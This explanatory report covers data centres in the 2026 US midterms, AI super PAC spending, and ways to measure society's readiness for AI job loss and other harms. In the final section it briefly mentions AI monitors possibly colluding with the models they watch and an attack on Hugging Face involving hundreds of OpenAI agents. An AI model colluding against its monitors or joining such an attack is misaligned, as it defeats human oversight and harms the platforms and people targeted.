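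Several winners had campaigned hard against data centres. In Ohio's Senate race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and won 50% to 45.1%, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governorship after accusing the incumbent, Greg Abbott, of welcoming data centres too eagerly. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews unseated Senator Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline".

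The AI industry spent heavily through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that these groups spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. The largest network, Leading the Future, wanted light regulation and a national law to override state laws. Its donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, had significant backing from Anthropic and wanted stronger safeguards.

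Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Graham's losing campaign. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost, but so many Republicans lost that day that these defeats are weak evidence of how much the spending mattered.

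Opponents of data centres also had money. The Associated Press reported that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one. Elon Musk spent $474 million, according to Capital B, far more than the AI super PACs, but he was supporting Republicans and conservative groups generally as well as candidates who favoured AI.

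### Did AI decide seats?

The day after the election, Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) claimed that the lawmakers keenest on AI were the most likely to lose. The magazine had rated every member of Congress on AI policy from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then, 13 were boosters.

That figure means little unless we know how many Republican incumbents were boosters. The table shows how the same 15 defeats would look with different numbers of boosters among a hypothetical 200 House Republicans running for re-election.

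| Boosters among the 200 | Boosters who lost | Other Republicans who lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (50%) | 13 of 100, or 13% | 2 of 100, or 2% |
| 160 (80%) | 13 of 160, or 8.1% | 2 of 40, or 5% |
| 174 (87%) | 13 of 174, or 7.5% | 2 of 26, or 7.7% |

Supporting AI looks disastrous in the first case and makes no difference in the last. Newsweek did not report the share, but it did report that Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97. Boosters were therefore probably common among Republicans, though the averages don't show how common.

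Newsweek also counted too early, before many of the Republican defeats. Its Senate figures are confusing because it describes two of five defeated Republicans as 60%, apparently by adding Graham, who had received a lot of AI money.

The national swing is a simpler explanation. Republicans won the national House vote by about 2.6 points in 2024 and lost it by 14 in 2026, a change of almost 17 points. A Republican who won by 10 points in 2024 would have lost by about seven if his district had moved with the country, whatever his views on AI.

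Ohio allows a rough check, because Brown made data centres so central to his campaign. Donald Trump won Ohio by 11.2 points in the 2024 presidential election and the whole country by 1.5. The movement towards the Democrats by 2026 was therefore:

Ohio: 11.2 + 4.9 = 16.1 points

whole country: 1.5 + 14 = 15.5 points

Ohio swung about as much as the rest of the country. This comparison could easily miss a small effect, because it mixes different kinds of election and Brown was a well-known former senator running against an incumbent. It also cannot detect an effect that was equally strong in every state. But it gives no sign that data centres won Brown many votes beyond the national swing.

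Exit polls suggest that AI mattered to many voters, but less than corruption and the cost of living. In an NBC poll cited by Engadget, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). In the Associated Press poll, only about a quarter called data centres "crucial", which suggested that the issue had not especially motivated voters. Trump's approval rating was 38%, and most voters thought the war with Iran was a mistake.

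The best evidence for an effect comes from the August survey, which its researchers described in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Among people who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have adopted their candidate's view of data centres during the campaign. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed a new data centre nearby but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

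Data centres probably helped some Democrats, if only by giving them a vivid example of high bills and favours for rich companies. That could have changed the result in a race decided by a few hundred votes. But no published evidence shows that it did so in any particular seat, and Democrats would very likely have won the House anyway.

### A vote about AI or about bills?

Most of the ballot measures dealt with electricity, water, land and who approves projects. None of these measures would stop a company from training a model elsewhere or help a worker whose employer replaces her with one. A voter who uses ChatGPT every day could reasonably support them all.

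The reasons people give for opposing data centres are also mostly local. In the August survey, 28% of those asked to explain their opposition in their own words mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI or the industry, and 10% utility costs. Quinnipiac's respondents mainly cited electricity costs, water use and noise. So living costs don't fully explain votes against data centres either. But Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Capital B that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time.

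Views of AI are still linked to views of data centres. In the CBS exit poll, voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to having one nearby. The cause could run in either direction. Distrust of AI may make people less willing to put up with noise from a data centre, even if noise is what they complain about, and people kept awake by the cooling fans may come to dislike AI.

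Some voters may be blaming data centres for increases in their energy bills that had other causes. The average energy bill in Ohio rose by 34% between 2022 and 2026, according to Slade and colleagues, but fuel prices and grid repairs also affect bills. Earlier voters may similarly have blamed foreigners for job losses caused by robots.

A survey experiment could help separate the two motives. Researchers could describe the same building to everyone, with the same noise, power use and water use, but tell half of them that it will train AI models and the other half that it will store hospital and bank records. If opposition is equally strong in both groups, people are objecting to the building. Any extra opposition in the first group would measure their feelings about AI.

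### States and the new Congress

Some states had acted before the election. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year ban on large data centres. Abbott, who had earlier promoted Texas as a centre of AI, paused new connections to the state's grid. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in the spring, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026). By November, Oregon had also paused some permits, and Pennsylvania was offering faster approval to developers who met its power-grid requirements.

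More regulation of data centres was likely to follow. Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 supported stronger regulation and 12 supported a ban or a moratorium, according to Data Center Watch figures cited by the Associated Press. Wisconsin's governor-elect, David Crowley, had opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent took a harder line. After winning, he was discussing rules that would require developers to disclose their water and energy use, show that the community supported a project, and protect other customers from its energy costs. An industry group warned that towns would lose tax revenue.

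The new Congress was not due to meet until January 2027. As of early December, Democrats wanted to begin with health care, the cost of living and investigations of the Trump administration. Slade and colleagues counted at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had supported a national moratorium on data centres, far short of a majority. A bill to stop households from paying for grid upgrades that data centres needed had failed before the election, even though a Republican, Husted, sponsored it.

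Stricter national rules would also need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and Democrats had 56 senators. Trump, who could veto a bill, had told communities that turning down data centres would leave them "backwards and poor". Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 290 votes in a full House, and Democrats had about 259 representatives.

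## Measuring and building readiness

A worker who loses her job to AI will depend more on her local unemployment office than on the rules for data centres. A government can find out in advance whether that office would cope with a surge in claims, but it has little evidence to work from, because no country has yet been through a large AI shock.

### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

AI companies usually test what a model can do before they release it, but the harm it does also depends on where people use it. A model that helps criminals break into computers is more dangerous to a country whose hospitals run outdated software than to one whose hospitals update theirs every week. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure these differences between countries.

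Societal resilience is commonly defined as the ability of a group to cope with outside stresses and disturbances. One way to measure it is to sort a country's characteristics into vulnerability (background conditions that make harm more likely), coping capacity (what the country can use right after a shock) and adaptive capacity (policies that reduce or prepare for the danger over several years). Coping and adapting can conflict. For example, an office that puts all its staff on clearing a backlog has nobody left to replace the computer system that caused it.

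| | Cyberattack | Chemical or biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on online services, number of past attacks | Hospital beds per person, general health, crowding |
| Coping capacity | Security specialists, speed of software updates | Medical stockpiles, trained emergency crews |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists, security standards | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA, long-term health planning |

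To choose indicators, researchers work out the steps by which a hazard would cause harm, then look for a number that represents each one. An attacker who wants to build a virus may need to order DNA, so it matters whether sellers check orders. If the attack succeeds, people will need medicine and hospital beds, so researchers count those too.

Gandhi and colleagues assessed Australia's readiness using public data. Australia had a perfect score for real-time disease reporting on the Global Health Security Index, an international ranking. But it had only 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 4.6, and did not require sellers to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Only two of six Queensland hospitals surveyed had trained for a chemical or biological attack in the previous year.

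The cybersecurity results were harder to reconcile. A United Nations agency placed Australia in the top tier of its 2024 cybersecurity index, but only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices that year. The index mainly measures laws, strategies and official bodies, so a country can score well before its agencies follow their own rules. Some indicators were also crude. The researchers estimated the number of cybersecurity professionals from Australia's 1.8 million developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, though most of those developers probably do other work.

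Gandhi and colleagues gave Australia no overall score, and found even the separate results hard to interpret without a standard for what counts as ready. A high rank shows only that other countries scored lower. The 2019 health security index ranked the United States first and Britain second, but both had more COVID-19 deaths per capita than many countries far below them.

Gandhi and colleagues suggest that AI developers could use such assessments to decide which safeguards a model needs in each country. This seems risky for hacking, because someone in a well-defended country can attack a hospital in a poorly defended one.

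The prototype leaves out unemployment. A version for job loss might measure how many households have less than a month's savings (vulnerability), how many days pass between a benefit claim and the first payment (coping capacity), and whether benefits extend automatically when jobs disappear (adaptive capacity).

### Important but not ready

Another approach is to ask people how well prepared they think society is. *Ready for What?* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 982 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person saw up to 17 cards describing challenges in AI and robotics. They rated each challenge from 1 to 5 on how much it would matter to address it, how difficult that would be, and how prepared the community was.

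The readiness question was about the community's resources, not the respondent's own skills. A nurse might be comfortable using AI and still doubt that her hospital had anyone to check the AI's results. The table shows average ratings for some of the cards.

| Challenge | Importance | Difficulty | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 4.35 | 4.21 | 3.28 |
| Ethical awareness | 4.30 | 3.94 | 3.04 |
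| Preparing for cyber risks | 4.25 | 4.03 | 3.05 |
| Smart travel | 3.37 | 2.98 | 3.64 |
| Robot chefs | 2.98 | 3.56 | 2.55 |
| Robot spa therapists | 2.46 | 3.27 | 2.36 |

People saw the largest gaps between importance and readiness in ethics, computer security and medicine. But the gap can also be small when readiness is low. It was only 0.10 for robot spa therapists, because people thought they mattered little and the community was unprepared for them.

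Each person's readiness ratings also varied a lot between challenges. Among the 864 people who rated every challenge, a person's highest and lowest readiness ratings typically differed by three points on the five-point scale. When someone rated a challenge one point more difficult than they usually did, they rated readiness for it about 0.2 points lower. People who found everything difficult were not clearly more pessimistic about readiness than others. A survey with only the question "Are we ready for AI?" would miss most of this variation.

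Engineers, designers, researchers and people in non-technical jobs tended to rate readiness lower than people in several computing and AI jobs. Engineers may know more about what goes wrong when a firm installs new machines, but the survey could not test this.

Wang and colleagues did not ask what help each group wanted, so the nearest evidence comes from optional comments. People who thought a challenge was important but the community was unprepared for it wrote more about privacy and security, while people who thought the community was well prepared wrote more about efficiency. The researchers suggest trying practical training where people lack confidence, and audits or clearer accountability where they lack trust. They had no evidence yet on whether either would work.

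The volunteers were not a representative sample of British workers. They could also be wrong about how prepared their communities were, since hardly anyone knows, for example, how many claims their local unemployment office can process in a week.

### A stress test for an unemployment fund

Bank regulators test whether a bank could survive a severe recession by working out what would happen to its money. A government could do the same for unemployment insurance. Suppose a fund holds $2.4 billion and normally takes in and pays out $100 million a month. Then AI causes widespread layoffs, and payments triple:

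monthly loss = $300 million − $100 million = $200 million

time until the fund is empty = $2.4 billion ÷ $200 million = 12 months

A year sounds like a reasonable time for a legislature to respond, but the calculation leaves out a lot.

| What the calculation omits | Effect on the fund | Effect on people out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Employers pay in less because they have fewer workers | If income falls by 20%, it is empty in about 11 months | Help may run out sooner |
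| Payments rise gradually, by $20 million a month until they have tripled | It lasts about 16½ months | The government has more time, but also less reason to act quickly |
| Some people are ineligible, such as graduates who have never had a job | It lasts longer | They receive nothing |
| The office processes claims slowly | It lasts longer at first | They wait for money they are owed |
| Benefits expire, often after six months | It lasts longer | They lose their income while still out of work |
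| The state can borrow from the federal government | Payments continue after it is empty | They keep their benefits, but employers may pay higher taxes later |

Several of these omissions make the fund last longer because people get less help. A government that looked only at the fund's balance could therefore think the system was working when it was failing.

Delays in processing claims can be very damaging, even when the fund has plenty of money. If an office can process 10,000 claims a week and receives 30,000 a week for ten weeks, it will end up with 200,000 unprocessed claims. The last person in the queue will then wait another 20 weeks and may be unable to pay the rent in the meantime.

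A better stress test would combine the financial calculation with a drill. The state could submit thousands of made-up claims to a copy of its computer system and measure how long staff took to approve them. The claims could include difficult cases, such as a freelance translator whose income had fallen 70% but who still had a few clients.

### Individual coping or institutional duty

The stress test puts the burden on institutions, but some experts put more of it on individuals. In *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026), Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center reports that the vast majority of the experts it surveyed wanted leaders to work together to prepare society for AI.

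That claim needs some caution. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* (2026) reports that 386 of the more than 4,000 people invited responded. Those who were already worried may have been more likely to take part. None of the published multiple-choice questions asked whether individuals or institutions should do more, and the call for institutions to act comes mainly from essays by about 200 people. The experts were fairly evenly divided on how well most people would adjust. 53% expected most people to be somewhat or very resilient, while 45% expected them to be a little resilient or not at all.

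In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Institutions Must Lead Now in Building Up Human Resilience*, Fernando Barrio, who teaches business and law at Queen Mary University of London, expects that countries with strong institutions and social protection will be able to challenge and shape AI systems, while people elsewhere will have to adapt to systems they cannot refuse. He thinks calling that adaptation resilience confuses coping with the ability to question a decision.

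The futurist John Smart gives individuals a larger role. In *The Ultimate Team-Up*, from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, he advises people to use AI regularly in small, controlled amounts and to consult at least two competing models before an important decision. He opposes relying on a fixed set of laws and expects millions of personal AI models to keep companies and governments in check.

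Smart's advice works best for decisions people make for themselves. Someone choosing a course can ask two chatbots and compare their answers. If a bank's AI refuses someone a loan, asking a second chatbot won't reverse the decision, but a legal right to have a person review it might. The applicant still needs to know enough to recognise a mistake and appeal. Personal AI could help with that, though Smart is too confident that it would also restrain the companies that build and run many of the models.

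People can become more capable while society becomes more fragile, as Joel Christoph, an economist and political scientist, told the Imagining the Digital Future Center. For instance, a student might learn faster with an AI tutor while schools, banks and hospitals all come to depend on the same few companies, a danger that testing the student would not reveal.

Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* (2026) lists proposals from the essays, including safety audits before companies release a model, a right to contest automated decisions, and taxes that discourage firms from replacing people. The proposals are unranked ideas for governments to consider, not existing programmes.

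### What governments have started

Several governments had begun to act by early 2026, mostly through training. In June 2025 the British government announced a partnership with large technology companies to teach AI skills to 7.5 million workers by 2030. In January 2026 it raised the target to 10 million and announced a unit to study AI's effects on work. A separate £187 million programme, TechFirst, was meant to bring digital and AI skills to schools and communities.

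These targets cover how many people take part, not whether the training helps. As with the 1962 American training act, it will be hard to separate the effect of a course from differences between the people who sign up and those who don't. A short course can help an office worker use a chatbot, but it will not save her job if her employer then needs only half as many people.

The White House's AI action plan of July 2025 recommended a research hub in the Department of Labor to study AI's effects on workers. It also directed the department to use existing money, where appropriate, to retrain people who lost their jobs to AI. The plan set no budget for this and no target for the number of workers to reach.

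In April 2025, Singapore began offering up to S$6,000 over six months to citizens who had lost their jobs involuntarily and had earned an average of no more than S$5,000 a month. Claimants have to look for work or take part in activities such as training. Before the scheme began, the government estimated that it would spend more than S$200 million a year and reach about 60,000 people.

The Singapore scheme does not require anyone to prove that AI caused a layoff, which avoids a problem that an AI version of Trade Adjustment Assistance would have. But it would exclude well-paid lawyers, because they earn too much, and graduates who have never worked. These two groups are among the most likely to need help if AI takes over office work first.

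### Preparing for one future or many

A government with a limited budget has to choose between measures that would help in many futures and measures designed for one. Faster unemployment payments would help after an ordinary recession as well as after layoffs caused by AI. A national fund to share the profits of superhuman AI would be little use if AI progress slowed. Retraining, which is popular with economists and the public, falls in between because it helps only while there are jobs to retrain for.

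Suppose faster payments are equally valuable in every future, and the profit-sharing fund is valuable only if AI progresses rapidly. The economists in the Chicago survey gave rapid progress by 2030 a 14% chance on average. For the fund to be worth as much as faster payments on average, its value under rapid progress would have to be:

1 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 7 times the value of faster payments

The fund could still pass this test if rapid progress would otherwise leave millions of people with no income. Preparing for one possible future can also be cheap. Officials could draft the law for the fund now and delay the expensive part until there is better evidence that the country needs it. But they can't delay everything, because a new tax system or a stockpile of medicine can take years to build.

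In his blog essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, lists measures that would help in most futures. They include research on making AI safer, better computer security, DNA screening, stronger laws against surveillance, and sharing AI's economic benefits widely. He also wants the people who oversee governments to have strong AI models of their own, so they can keep up with the officials they are meant to check.

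Barak doubts that pausing AI development would automatically give society useful time to adapt. Governments reacted to COVID-19 within weeks but have been slow to deal with climate change, and he thinks AI's effects could be gradual and disputed, like those of climate change. The long delay before American states adopted workmen's compensation supports his view. A pause would do little for displaced workers unless the government used the time to improve the benefits office.

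### Control and the concentration of power

Some measures that reduce one danger increase another. If only the government and a few approved companies can use the most advanced AI, terrorists will find it harder to get help with a biological weapon. But the government and those companies will also have a tool that courts, journalists and political opponents lack. Barak worries that they could use it to watch citizens or punish critics, especially since an AI model might carry out orders that would lead a human official to resign or tell a newspaper.

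In one scenario he describes, the public blames AI for job losses and turns against it. Data-centre construction slows, and companies reserve scarce computing power for their richest customers. After a terrorist group uses AI in an attack, the American government restricts all new models to AI companies and security agencies. China begins its own secret programme, and fear then pushes the two countries towards war.

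The November votes against data centres resemble an early step in Barak's scenario, but the rest of it depends on governments making several bad decisions in a row. The scenario is more useful as a warning about panic than as a forecast.

Barak would rather keep advanced models widely available, with narrow restrictions on specific dangers and AI systems that monitor for misuse. He works at OpenAI, which makes money from wide access, though he writes in a personal capacity. His proposal depends on the AI monitors not secretly cooperating with the models they watch. Windows on Theory acknowledges that this could change as models become more capable. The attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part, is a reason to test the monitors carefully before relying on them.

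He is also too optimistic about democracy. He argues that if AI hurt most voters economically, the government would have to respond. That may be true, but the government could ignore a smaller group, as it ignored many American factory workers after 1990.

His case for narrow restrictions is stronger. A government could let only approved laboratories use AI to design viruses while everyone else kept the same model for ordinary work. Reporters and courts would still have AI about as good as the government's. The restriction works only if the company can keep users from unlocking the restricted ability, which is much harder once anyone can download and alter the model.
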